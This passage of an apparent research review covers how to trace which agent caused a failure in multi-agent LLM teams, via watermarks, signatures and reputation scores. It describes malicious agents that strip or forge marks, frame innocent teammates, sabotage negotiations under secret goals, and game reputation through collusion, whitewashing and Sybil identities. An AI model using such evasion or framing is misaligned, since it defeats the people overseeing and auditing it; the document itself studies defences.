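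Nian and colleagues then tested whether the recovered names help to identify the agent at fault. They replaced every agent's name with "Agent" in logs from the Who&When collection and used Llama 3.1 8B to look for the agent at fault. The table shows how often it identified the right one.

| Procedure | Names intact | Names removed | Names recovered from the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
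| Binary search | 44.1% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% |

The fall to 4.2% is less dramatic than it looks, because when every agent has the same name, a model that finds the right message has no correct name to give. Finding the right step doesn't require a name, and the all-at-once procedure's accuracy on that task fell only from 12.5% to 9.7%, then rose to 10.7% with the signal. Even with the signal, the model failed to name the right agent in about three quarters of cases, so its answer is a weak basis for accusing anyone. The signal was more useful when the names were intact but the breaks between messages were in the wrong places. The all-at-once procedure then named the right agent in 36.7% of cases, compared with 24.5% without the signal.

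The signal survives ordinary handling fairly well. Translating the text into French and back reduced token accuracy by 2.4%, and going through Chinese reduced it by 5.3%. The signal is harder to detect in short messages, and accuracy fell to about 81% with a window of 16 tokens. The Searcher's message would be especially difficult because it contains figures copied from a page. The page determines each digit, and a slight change to the scores will not alter it, so the twelve disputed figures would carry almost none of the signal.

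The method's most important limitation is that it assumes cooperative agents. Nian and colleagues state that deliberate removal and forgery are outside its scope. A malicious agent whose operator controls its software could leave the signal out or have another model reword its message. If the agent obtained the Coder's key, it could write in the Coder's name. The auditor could do the same, since the key that detects the signal also creates it. An auditor can check a signature without the secret key needed to create one, so signed messages are better evidence where the operator can keep them.

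### Marks in what the agents do

Logs often keep an agent's actions but not its exact words, so some researchers put the mark in the choice of action. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMark*, ask the agent to give a probability for each action it could take next, and then let software choose. Suppose the Searcher gives 50% to opening the city's page, 30% to searching the web and 20% to downloading a spreadsheet. The software rearranges these probabilities into groups with equal chances inside each group:

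- a 20% chance of a group with only the page;
- a 20% chance of a group with the page and the search;
- a 60% chance of a group with all three.

The secret key determines the group, and the next bits of the agent's identification number determine the action within it. Each action keeps its original probability; the page, for example, gets 20% + 10% + 20% = 50%. Anyone with the key and the probabilities can recover the bits by repeating the procedure.

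Because the probabilities don't change, the mark hardly affected the agents' work. They completed 89.3% of a set of simulated household tasks with it and 89.5% without it. A cruder watermark, which favoured a secret half of the actions, lowered this to 78.8%. The code also tolerates missing steps, because each recorded bit combines several bits of the identification number, and any large enough set of recorded bits is enough to recover the number.

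However, the investigator needs more than the minimum number of bits. In a test with a 128-bit number, a wrong key passed the check in 61% of trials when the investigator had only the minimum, and in 0.5% with eight extra bits. An agent reveals only about five bits per task on ToolBench, a benchmark in which agents choose among online tools, so collecting 136 bits would take about 28 such tasks.

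AgentMark also depends on an exact record of what the agent saw. When Huang and colleagues reworded the agent's observations without changing the facts, the decoded bits matched the originals at only 16.8% of steps. They did not test an attacker who knows the scheme and edits the log to defeat it.

*TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker of that kind, a company that resells somebody else's agent under its own brand, stores all the logs, and edits them to hide where the agent came from. TRACE uses two separate marks. For the first, the key and the previous action determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the largest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the action's probability. This also leaves the action probabilities unchanged. The detector gives each chosen action the score −ln(1 − *r*), which averages 1 for an unmarked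 agent and more for a marked one.

The size of the increase depends on how free the choice was. Gao and colleagues prove that the average is at least 1 + *H*/2, where *H* is the entropy of the choice in nats. The average is about 2.1 with four equally likely actions. It is exactly 1 with only one possible action, so that action carries no signal, just as a copied digit carries none in a text watermark.

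The second mark is the number of records after each action. The key and the action's position in the log determine whether there should be one or two, and the software adds a redundant record where necessary. Rewording the log doesn't change this count.

Gao and colleagues attacked both marks, as well as AgentMark, on ToolBench. They either deleted observations at random or had a language model replace the recorded actions with other plausible ones. The table gives the detection score *z*, which is the number of standard deviations above the average for unmarked logs. The researchers count a score of 2 or more as a detection.

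| Mark | Unedited log | 70% of observations deleted | Heaviest rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentMark | 15.9 | 8.7 | −4.0 |
| TRACE, choice of action | 11.3 | 4.1 | −3.5 |
| TRACE, number of records | 14.3 | below 2 | 14.3 |

At least one of TRACE's marks survived each attack, except when the attacker both deleted 70% of the observations and rewrote 60% or more of the actions. The 14.3 under rewriting follows from the definition of "rewriting" used here, which is changing the content of records without adding or removing any. If a reseller adds false decisions or deletes real ones, the defence is to compare the reseller's log with the developer's own record of what the agent did.

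These scores come from many tasks combined. A ToolBench task contains about 1.4 decisions with a real choice, and the record count identified every marked agent at a 1% false-positive rate only after ten tasks. On household tasks, which have 23 to 25 decisions each, a single run was enough in 85% to 94% of cases, depending on the mark. Neither TRACE nor AgentMark could show which agent took a single disputed action.

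A third method again marks the agent's words, but leaves its actions alone. *Is This Your Agent?* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents that keep updating their memory and skills, which changes the probabilities that AgentMark relies on. When the verifier didn't have the original probabilities and had to ask for them again, AgentMark recovered only 12% to 71% of the bits. The paper's own method, DASMark, trains the agent to write the sentence before it uses a tool in one of two slightly different styles. One style followed by the other means 0, and the reverse order means 1. The decoder compares neighbouring sentences, so a change that affects both equally cancels out.

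DASMark recovered 94.8% of the bits on average, but an identification number is correct only if every bit is correct. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, an eight-bit number comes out right only 65% of the time. After a language model reworded the sentences, accuracy per bit fell to between 58% and 88%, depending on the type of task, where guessing would give 50%. Zhong and colleagues leave forgery to future work.

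TRACE gives the best evidence that a mark can survive even when whoever keeps the log is dishonest, but all these methods assume that the agent's developer is honest. That assumption is reasonable when a developer wants to prove that a reseller is using its agent. After a failure, though, the developer may be the suspect, and it has no reason to add a mark that would incriminate it.

### Framing an innocent agent

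A malicious agent, like the insider that Du and Chen describe, may also try to shift the blame to an innocent agent. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) lists obscuring accountability and impersonation as separate classes of threat. Nobody seems to have measured how often an attempt to frame an agent would fool investigators.

*Illusion* (2026) is a defence that hides which agents in a team talk to each other by adding fake messages between them. A language model designs the fakes from the sender's role and logs of earlier runs. It is told to match the sender's style and make each message read like the sender's natural next turn. An attacker could use the same method to write messages that pass for another agent's.

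Even a small risk of imitation makes a match in style much weaker evidence. Suppose five agents, including the Coder, are equally likely to have written a harmful message. The style test points to the Coder 98% of the time if the Coder wrote it and 2% of the time if another agent did. If the test points to the Coder, the probability that the Coder wrote the message is 0.2 × 0.98 / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.02), or about 92%. Now suppose that if another agent wrote the message, there is a 25% chance that it imitated the Coder well enough to match as often as the Coder's own messages do. The chance of a false match rises from 2% to 26%, and the probability that the Coder wrote the message falls to about 49%.

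An attacker could also copy a passage from one of the Coder's old messages into a new and damaging context. The passage would still carry the Coder's signal, because the signal in Implicit Execution Tracing depends on the key and the words but not on the task. Signatures prevent this reuse if the signed text includes the task and the step number.

Style, watermarks and signatures don't help when the attacker gets the innocent agent to make the error itself. If a malicious Orchestrator gives the Searcher a link to an altered copy of the city's page, the Searcher will faithfully copy the wrong figures and sign them. All three will correctly identify the Searcher as the author. A record of the link and the page it received could clear the Searcher.

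## How reputation scores are computed and used

When the evidence from a failed run leaves two suspects, an investigator may compare their reputation scores, which summarise how each agent did on earlier tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, the public and checkable history of an agent's reliability, from trust, the private threshold someone sets before delegating a particular task. An operator might accept a score of 0.8 for looking up permit figures but require 0.99 for making payments.

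Most scores help operators choose agents for future work or decide how much freedom to give them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a scheme in which agents with low scores work under spending limits and compulsory oversight, while those with high scores work with little intervention. A score that is good enough for choosing agents may still mislead an investigator who is trying to determine which agent caused a past failure.

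### Counting good and bad outcomes

The best-known formula comes from online markets, where strangers have to decide whether to deal with one another. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, give an agent with *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones the score

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

A Searcher with 48 good lookups and 2 bad ones scores 49/52, or 0.94. The formula starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, the probability density of each rate *p* is proportional to *p*^*r* × (1 − *p*)^*s*, and the score is the mean of this beta distribution. An agent without a history scores 0.5, and one good outcome raises this to 0.67.

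The score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An agent with 48 successes out of 50 and an agent with 16 out of 16 both score 0.94. For high-stakes decisions, *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate, which is 0.87 for the first agent and 0.81 for the second. The paper also keeps a separate score for each subject, so an agent with a good record in programming starts at 0.5 in medicine.

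In Jøsang and Ismail's system, a partly satisfactory outcome can add 0.5 to both the good and bad counts, and a valuable transaction can count for more than a trivial one. If several parties report on the same agent, the system adds up their counts after reducing each report's weight according to the reporter's own record. One good report counts almost in full if the reporter has 1,000 good outcomes and no bad ones, as 0.29 of a good outcome if the reporter has three of each, and as nothing if the reporter is unknown.

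### Forgetting old outcomes

The beta formula assumes that an agent's chance of success never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. That is a poor assumption for an agent whose vendor may replace the underlying model overnight. Jøsang and Ismail let old outcomes fade by means of a forgetting factor *λ* between 0 and 1. After each task,

new *r* = *λ* × old *r* + latest good outcome,

and *s* changes in the same way. If *λ* is 0.9, *r* can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so even an agent that never fails can't score more than 11/12, or 0.92. If such an agent starts failing every time, its score drops below 0.5 after seven failures. Without forgetting, an agent with 1,000 good outcomes would need more than 1,000 failures to get there.

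The drawback is a noisier score. With *λ* at 0.9, an agent that fails on 2% of its tasks averages 0.90 in the long run, and one that fails on 10% averages 0.83. One recent failure makes a bigger difference than this, lowering an otherwise perfect agent's score from 0.92 to 0.83, so a single reading is often not enough to tell the two agents apart.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution* makes scores fade with time instead of with new outcomes. A score's distance from 0.5 halves every 30 days, so a score of 0.96 falls to 0.73 after a month without work. This is reasonable for choosing an agent today, but an investigator wants to know how reliable the agent was when the failure happened, and should use the score from just before then.

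### Letting agents do the counting

Computing reputation scores requires judging which outcomes were good. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) used language models to make this judgment. Five agents negotiated over a project such as a drone delivery service, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent had a secret goal of preventing a deal. The same five agents played 20 of these negotiation games. After each game, every agent counted the good and bad things it had seen each of the others do, and a program turned the counts into beta scores with a forgetting factor of 0.9.

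In the main tests, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 89% to 95% of their assessments, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Honest agents ended up with scores of 0.75 to 0.80. The saboteur ended up with 0.42 to 0.51, close to the 0.5 that newcomers start with, because the models recorded far less bad conduct by the saboteur than good conduct by everyone else. An operator could identify the saboteur in a fixed group of five, but a cut-off low enough to spare newcomers would often spare the saboteur too.

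Tough but honest negotiators are harder to tell from a saboteur. Sarker and colleagues also tried replacing the counts with a checklist. One item, "counterfactual blame", was the share of narrowly defeated proposals that an agent had voted against. Reversing any one of those "no" votes would have saved the deal, so this is the but-for test again, and it can't distinguish a saboteur from an agent that honestly disliked the offer. Gemini agents using the checklist ranked an honest party below the saboteur in about 10% of comparisons. When they voted on a proposal from a party they distrusted, that party was usually an honest hard bargainer.

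Knowing the scores did not by itself lead to significantly more deals. When the instructions also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes, the Grok agents' agreement rate was 9 to 23 percentage points higher than that of agents without scores. The Gemini agents formed more accurate scores than the Grok agents but gained less from them.

### Weighting each rating by the rater's standing

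Jøsang and Ismail's discount requires a prior view of each rater. EigenTrust calculates all the raters' reputations together. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing networks in which some members handed out fake files (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, 2003).

Each member *i* first takes its number of good dealings with member *j* minus the number of bad ones, and replaces a negative result with 0. It then divides by its total over all members, which gives *c*ᵢⱼ, the share of its trust that goes to *j*. Because the shares add up to 1, nobody can gain influence by handing out enormous ratings. The members' scores *t* come from repeating the update

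new *t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) × (*c*₁ⱼ*t*₁ + *c*₂ⱼ*t*₂ + … + *c*ₙⱼ*t*ₙ) + *a* × *p*ⱼ

until they settle. The sum weights every rating by the rater's current score. The last term gives a fixed portion *a* of all trust to pre-trusted members, such as the network's founders. If there are *m* of them, *p*ⱼ is 1/*m* for each and 0 for everyone else.

Suppose three agents have these balances of good over bad dealings:

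| Rater | Checker | Searcher | Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | – | 6 | 2 |
| Searcher | 5 | – | −3 |
| Coder | 4 | 4 | – |

The Checker gives 0.75 of its trust to the Searcher and 0.25 to the Coder. The Searcher gives everything to the Checker, since its balance with the Coder is negative, and the Coder splits its trust evenly. Let the Checker be the only pre-trusted agent, with *a* = 0.2 and starting scores of 1, 0 and 0. The first update gives

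- Checker: 0.8 × (1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0) + 0.2 = 0.20
- Searcher: 0.8 × (0.75 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.60
- Coder: 0.8 × (0.25 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 0.20

After more updates, the scores settle at 0.53 for the Checker, 0.36 for the Searcher and 0.11 for the Coder. The Checker's opinion contributes 0.32 of the Searcher's 0.36, and the Coder's contributes 0.04.

The scores depend heavily on which members are pre-trusted. If the operator had pre-trusted the Coder instead, the same dealings would have given it a score of 0.28. Pre-trusting some members also prevents a group whose members rate only one another from keeping all the trust it receives. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a malicious agent among the pre-trusted would compromise the results, and suggest choosing very few.

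In their simulations, choosing sources at random led to many fake downloads. When members chose sources with a probability proportional to the sources' scores, only about 10% of downloads were fake, even when malicious members acting independently made up as much as 70% of the network. Most of those fake downloads came from honest members who had shared a bad file by mistake. Always choosing the highest-scoring source would have overloaded it. Members with a score of 0 got a fixed 10% chance of selection so that newcomers could prove themselves.

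EigenTrust scores don't help much in deciding which agent caused a particular failure. They add up to 1 across the group, so an agent's score usually falls when the group grows, even if its behavior stays the same. The Searcher's score of 0.36 doesn't mean that it succeeds 36% of the time. An agent with a terrible record and an agent with no record both score 0. The method also assumes that members who provide good files give honest ratings, but an agent that is excellent at finding permit figures can be bad at judging code.

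### Credibility scores for a team's answers

In a market, the buyer knows who sold the goods. A team of agents often produces a single answer, and somebody has to divide the credit. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, do this after every question:

1. **Reward.** A judge rates the team's answer from −1 (misleading) to 1 (good).
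2. **Contribution.** If the agents worked separately, the system divides the reward with the Shapley value. If they talked to one another, removing an agent would have changed what the others wrote, so a language model reads the conversation and estimates each agent's share of the final answer.
3. **Update.** Every agent starts at 0.5, and its new score is its old score × (1 + *η* × contribution × reward), where *η* sets the speed of learning.
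4. **Weighting.** On the next question, the answers of agents with higher scores carry more weight. Either a formula averages the answers with the scores as weights, or a coordinating language model sees both the answers and the scores.

With *η* at 0.1, an agent that starts with a score of 0.50 and contributes 40% of a wrong answer drops to 0.48. An agent that contributed nothing should keep its score. But in a published example, the scores of two such agents rose after a wrong answer, one of them from 0.484 to 0.494. The numbers fit a version of the formula that first subtracts the average contribution, which is 0.2 in a team of five. Under that version, an agent that contributes less than average gains reputation when the answer is wrong and loses it when the answer is right.

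Most tests used three malicious agents and two honest ones, all running on small models. Credibility scores raised accuracy in nearly every combination of model and task. With Qwen2.5, the team's accuracy on school mathematics was 65% when the coordinator worked without scores and 75.5% when it used them. A malicious majority doesn't automatically control the scores, because the reward comes from a judge outside the team.

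The evidence that credibility scores can resist a malicious majority is weaker than these gains suggest. On multiple-choice mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy stayed at about 31% whether one or four agents were malicious, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On school mathematics, a plain majority vote beat the credibility scores even though most voters were malicious. This could happen only because the malicious agents sometimes switched to the right answer, perhaps because the honest ones had persuaded them. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may be harder to influence.

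The scores in both published examples are close together. The two highest-scoring agents have less combined weight than the other three, so any three agents that agreed would still win a weighted vote. The coordinating model can defer to the top two anyway.

Reputation scores depend heavily on the judge that assigns them. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the much weaker Llama 3.2 as judge, accuracy with Qwen2.5 on school mathematics fell by 54%. On programming tasks, even GPT-4o mini often gave full marks to code that didn't work. The team using reputation scores then solved at most 16% of the problems, while a single Llama agent had solved 32% before any discussion. A better judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that it might make more sense to have that judge do the task itself.

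### Scoring every message

Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, avoid dividing up a joint answer by scoring each message separately. Their detector is a small language model trained on more than 100,000 pairs of messages from simulated attacks. For a good message *g* and a bad message *b*, training reduces

−ln *σ*(*R*(*g*) − *R*(*b*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*),

which pushes the good message's score *R*(*g*) above the bad one's. A second term, built in the same way, compares the good message with a reference answer. After each round of discussion, every protected agent scores the messages it received, adds the *k* lowest-scoring senders to its own blacklist and ignores them from then on. Other agents may still listen to them.

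According to the abstract, SentinelNet detects close to 100% of malicious agents within two rounds. But in a comparison with other detectors across six sets of questions, it missed 9% to 14% of malicious agents and wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest ones. Overall, it classified 86% to 92% of agents correctly, compared with 68% to 73% for G-Safeguard, the detector trained on labelled attacks.

Feng and Pan call their score "credit", but only the blacklist carries over from earlier rounds, so a hundred good messages do not protect an agent whose next one ranks near the bottom. The rule also blacklists *k* agents in the first round even if the team has no malicious members. Since the training labels depend on whether an answer was correct, a low score is better evidence that a message is wrong than that its author is malicious.

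### How mistakes about blame enter the record

Unless an agent's own output can be checked directly, each bad mark against it is a judgment about who caused a failure, and can be as wrong as any other such judgment. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why older reputation systems don't carry over to agent debates, where only the joint answer is visible.

A round published by Ebrahimi and colleagues shows that a drop in an agent's score can be debatable. The team answered C, but the right answer was D. One agent argued for C throughout, and its score barely moved. Another started with B, switched to C and ended with the correct D. The judge gave this agent the largest share of the blame for the wrong answer, and it lost the most credibility. That could be fair if the agent persuaded others while it still favoured C, but someone who saw only the scores would not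 know that the blame was debatable.

Even a good investigator leaves errors in the record. Suppose the Searcher causes 100 failures in 1,000 tasks, and the investigator names the right agent 82% of the time, as Claude Opus 5 did on the hand-crafted Who&When logs. If the other 18 failures are blamed on the Checker, its record shows a failure rate of 1.8% although it made no mistakes, and the Searcher's shows 8.2% instead of 10%. Design flaws also distort the record. If the Orchestrator repeatedly leaves the year out of its requests, the Searcher is blamed for failures that would also have happened with any replacement.

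The errors can also reinforce themselves. If two agents are equally reliable, their logs rarely show which of them failed, and the investigator always blames the one with the worse record, then the first blame is assigned by chance and the same agent is blamed for every uncertain failure after that. After ten such failures, one agent has ten bad marks and the other has none, though each probably caused about five. Dividing the blame for an uncertain failure between the suspects prevents this, and the beta formula accepts fractional counts.

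A stricter rule is to leave uncertain failures out of the scores. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution* changes a score only when somebody outside the team has settled what happened. In *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a system that combines signed records with reputation scores, but they acknowledge that signing a record doesn't make it true.

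### What a record adds to one investigation

Suppose that agent A fails on 2% of its tasks and agent B on 10%. After a run goes wrong, an investigator knows that exactly one of them failed. The evidence in the log is three times as likely if A failed as if B did. From the log alone, the probability that A is responsible is 75%.

Based on their records, however, B is more likely than A to have failed. Before anyone looks at the log, the chance that B fails and A doesn't is 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098, and the chance that A fails and B doesn't is 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018.

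| Who failed | Chance from the records | Weight from the log | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.018 | 3 | 0.054 |
| Only B | 0.098 | 1 | 0.098 |

B's share of the total is 0.098/0.152, or about 64%. Taking the record into account therefore makes B, rather than A, the more likely culprit, and the evidence in the log would have to point to A over B by more than 5.4 to 1 to change that. B's share is still far below the stricter of the two earlier thresholds for an accusation, 90%, though both agents exceed the looser one, 20%.

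The result also depends on how well the investigator knows the two failure rates. If each rate comes from only 50 tasks, A has failed once and B five times. The beta formula then estimates their failure rates at 2/52 and 6/52, and the probability that B is responsible drops to 52%.

The formula treats newcomers much worse. If B were an agent with no history, its score of 0.5 would imply that it fails half the time. The same calculation would then give a 94% probability that B is the culprit, even though the log favours A's guilt by 3 to 1. B would pass the 90% threshold with no evidence against it. An investigator should instead start newcomers at the usual failure rate of similar agents. If that rate is 5%, the probability falls to 46%.

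### When the record should count

B's 10% failure rate is a sound guide if it comes from the same kind of task and the same kind of failure, under the same model and instructions, and from cases that somebody settled on good evidence. If B's past failures were all misread tables and the present one is a leaked password, the 10% is of little use in judging whether B leaked it. If the two agents are equally likely to leak passwords, the log is the only evidence for suspecting one more than the other, and A remains the more likely culprit at 75%. An agent may also have a poor record only because it always gets the hardest tasks.

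The investigator must also avoid counting B's record twice. If the person or model that read the log already knew about B's past failures, that knowledge may have influenced the 3 to 1 figure. Including B in the list of suspects only because of its history can also count the record twice. Hiding the records until the log reader has given an answer prevents the first problem.

How much weight to give a sound record depends on the purpose. A developer who has time to inspect only one agent should begin with B, and loses little if the guess is wrong. The record is weaker grounds for penalizing B for this failure. In 100 cases like this one, B would be innocent in about 36, and would be penalized in all of them because of its past behavior. A would never be penalized, and its record would stay clean, which would make B an even likelier suspect in the next case.

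The operator may still have a good reason to replace B, since an agent that fails on one task in ten may not be worth keeping, whoever caused this failure. That decision is about future tasks and doesn't require a finding that B was responsible for this failure. To keep the two questions apart, an investigator can report separately that the log favours A's guilt by 3 to 1 and that the records favour B's by 5.4 to 1. B's vendor can then dispute the records without having to dispute the log.

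## How reputation scores are gamed

A reputation score is reliable only if the agent keeps behaving as it did before, the ratings are honest, and each agent has one name of its own and keeps it. Attackers can violate each of these conditions, often with little effort.

### Spending a good record

The simplest attack is to behave well until the score is high and then misbehave. Suppose a Searcher delivers 50 correct lookups and then falsifies five. Its score under the beta formula, (good outcomes + 1)/(all outcomes + 2), is still 51/57, or 0.89. An honest newcomer with five correct lookups and no errors scores 6/7, or 0.86, so an operator who chooses the agent with the higher score would choose the one that falsified results.

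A longer record pays for more misconduct. If the operator's cut-off is 0.8, an agent with *r* good outcomes can afford up to

(*r* + 1)/0.8 − *r* − 2

bad ones before it drops below. That allows 11 bad outcomes after 50 good ones, and 249 after 1,000.

Giving older outcomes less weight removes most of this allowance. With a forgetting factor of 0.9 per outcome, the five falsified lookups lower the Searcher's score to 0.57, well below the honest newcomer's 0.84. Even an agent with 1,000 good outcomes falls below 0.8 after two failures in a row.

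This protection can also penalize honest agents. An agent that fails at random on 5% of its tasks has a 21% chance of failing twice in a row at some point in 100 tasks, which would put it below the same cut-off. Forgetting also helps the saboteur recover, because eleven correct lookups raise its score from 0.57 back above 0.8.

The attacker can also choose when to cheat. A Searcher might build a good record on routine permit figures, then exploit that record to cheat on a single large payment.

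A record built this way is worse for an investigator than no record. In the earlier example of agents A and B, past failure rates of 2% and 10% shifted the odds against B by a factor of 5.4. A saboteur can gain A's advantage by working carefully until it attacks, and suspicion then falls on a careless but honest teammate.

### False ratings and collusion

When other agents supply the ratings, an attacker can lie about a rival. If a Searcher has 48 good outcomes and 2 bad ones, 20 false complaints lower its score from 0.94 to 0.68. Jøsang and Ismail's discount gives no weight to reports from unknown raters, but it doesn't stop false reports from raters that first built up good records.

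Colluding agents can also praise each other. EigenTrust, which weights each rating by the rater's own score, limits this but doesn't prevent it. Suppose that in the earlier example, with the Checker as the only pre-trusted agent, the Searcher gives all its trust to a fourth agent that has never done any work, and the fourth agent gives all its trust back. The scores settle at:

| | Before | After |
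|---|---|---|
| Checker | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Searcher | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Coder | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Fourth agent | – | 0.33 |

The idle agent now outranks the Checker, the one agent that the operator trusted from the start. The two colluding agents pass the trust they receive to each other and lose only the 20% that EigenTrust returns to the Checker at each update. Raising that share to 50% cuts the fourth agent's score to 0.14, but the scores then depend less on how the agents behaved and more on whom the operator initially trusted.

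### Cheap new names

An agent with a bad record can drop its identity and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing. The beta formula gives newcomers a score of 0.5, so any agent below that gains by starting again. If newcomers start at 0, whitewashing no longer raises anyone's score, but honest newcomers have trouble finding work.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved that every solution to this problem has a drawback. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other loses 1. After every round, some players leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the full and correct history of every name, but can't tell a new player from an old one that has changed its name.

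When players have permanent names, they can deter cheating by punishing whoever cheated in the previous round. If players can change names freely, this fails because a cheater can take a new name and meet a trusting partner again. Full cooperation is still possible if everyone agrees to stop cooperating forever after a single act of cheating, but then one malicious player or one accidental keystroke ends cooperation for everyone.

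Friedman and Resnick allow for a small, persistent chance of mistakes. They prove that when there are many players, no equilibrium sustains much more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept bad treatment at first.

The dues can deter players from cheating and returning under a new name. A player who cheats an established partner gains 1 immediately. If it returns under a new name, its next partner cheats it, so it earns −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Cheating therefore brings no net gain on average if the player has at least an even chance of playing the next round. Honest newcomers have to take the same loss.

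An entry fee would let the others trust newcomers immediately, but it keeps out players who expect to gain little. Friedman and Resnick also propose once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. A certificate provider gives each person a single name for each setting, such as a group of support forums, without revealing who the person is. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the operator, because one person can start thousands of agents. Neither remedy stops an agent from building up a good record and then using it to cheat. The model also leaves out false ratings, since it assumes the public history is correct.

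### One operator behind many names

In a Sybil attack, one party operates many identities that appear independent. John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* showed that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic conditions. A system can make every participant solve a computing puzzle, but an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten participants. If the puzzles are solved at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer and pass as any number. A central authority helps only if it checks who is behind each application, because issuing a key to anyone who asks doesn't limit the number of identities.

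Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can prevent fake identities from influencing scores. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so that swapping the agents' names only swaps their scores. The result assumes that agents can freely create identities and ratings among them, and that the function doesn't give everyone the same score.

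The proof relies on copying the network. Suppose the Checker has the top score and the Coder the lowest. The Coder's operator registers a fake copy of every agent and makes the copies rate one another exactly as the originals do. The network now has two identical halves. Since a symmetric function does not depend on agents' names, it must give the fake Checker the same score as the real one, so the Coder's operator now owns an agent with a top score.

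A Sybil-proof score therefore has to start from an agent or group that somebody already trusts. EigenTrust does this when it has pre-trusted members, but that doesn't make it Sybil-proof. If the idle fourth agent in the example were a second identity of the Searcher, the Searcher's operator would have raised its total score from 0.36 to 0.74.

Cheng and Friedman describe another approach, which measures how much trust can flow from one agent to another. The capacity of each link is the number of good dealings minus the number of bad ones. In the same example, the capacity is 6 from the Checker to the Searcher, 2 from the Checker to the Coder, and 4 from the Coder to the Searcher. So 6 units of trust can flow directly from the Checker to the Searcher and 2 more can flow through the Coder, for a total of 8. The Searcher can invent a thousand identities and give them links of any capacity, but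 trust from the Checker can reach them only through the Searcher, so they never receive more than 8 units in total.

*AgentValve* (2026) applies a limit of this kind to payments between AI agents. It warns that a buyer who bases a payment decision directly on a global reputation score may risk an arbitrarily large sum.

The flow method gives a different score to each agent that asks, so it doesn't produce a public score. A newcomer that nobody has dealt with gets 0, and an attacker can still earn 8 units of trust honestly and then abuse them. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) argues that networks whose members work for one another need stronger conditions than Cheng and Friedman's.

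### MiniRep: judging the current answer too

Zhang and colleagues built *MiniRep* for teams whose agents all answer the same question. It reduces an agent's influence as soon as its current answer looks bad, whatever its record. In one of their examples, ten agents look for the centre of a circle. Seven give the correct answer, (3, −1), and three malicious agents with excellent records give (3, 1). If each malicious agent has a weight of 3 and each honest one a weight of 1, the wrong answer wins a reputation-weighted vote 9 to 7.

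MiniRep handles each question in four stages:

1. **Judging the answers.** MiniRep estimates the quality *q* of each answer from its agreement with the others and from the opinion of a small language model trained to recognise correct answers. A second small model looks for signs of manipulation, such as text that tries to override instructions or falsely claims that everyone agrees. The system blocks up to 30% of the agents as suspects, as well as any answer it can't read.
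2. **Adjusting the weights.** It multiplies each agent's historical weight by exp(3(*q* − *q*ₘ) − 8*r*), where *q*ₘ is the median quality and *r* measures risk from the current answer and past suspicions. Blocked agents and agents with a suspicious history get further reductions.
3. **Limiting clones.** A clone group is a set of agents that run on the same underlying model. If a group has *m* members and its strongest member has weight *p*, the group's total weight can't exceed *p*[1 + 0.15(√*m* − 1)]. Three equal clones together count as 1.11 agents, and ten count as 1.32. MiniRep then selects seven of the ten agents, preferably from at least three groups, and combines their answers.
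4. **Updating the records.** The record of recent quality moves 30% of the way towards a worse result but only 8% of the way towards a better one. A flagged agent also stays under restriction for about three tasks.

Suppose the three malicious answers escape blocking, but their quality is 0.3 below the median and *r* is 0.1. Each one's weight then falls from 3 to 3 × exp(−1.7), or 0.55, and the correct answer wins by about 7 to 1.6 even before the limit on clones is applied. The uneven update works against agents that alternate between good and bad behavior. After one bad answer, an agent needs nine good ones to recover half the recent quality it lost.

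Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep on 100 tasks from each of three collections: competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval Pro) and recognising emotions in text (GoEmotions). Three of the ten agents were malicious. The seven attacks were partly based on Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru's *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*. In some, the malicious agents agreed on a wrong answer or argued for it in different words. In others, they behaved well for 30 tasks before attacking, or changed a single number or operation in a sound answer. Combining the seven attacks with four mixes of strong and weak models and four choices of which agents to corrupt gave 112 conditions per collection.

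The table shows average scores under attack. TrueSkill is a rating system for players of online games.

| Method | MATH | HumanEval Pro | GoEmotions, exact match | GoEmotions, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
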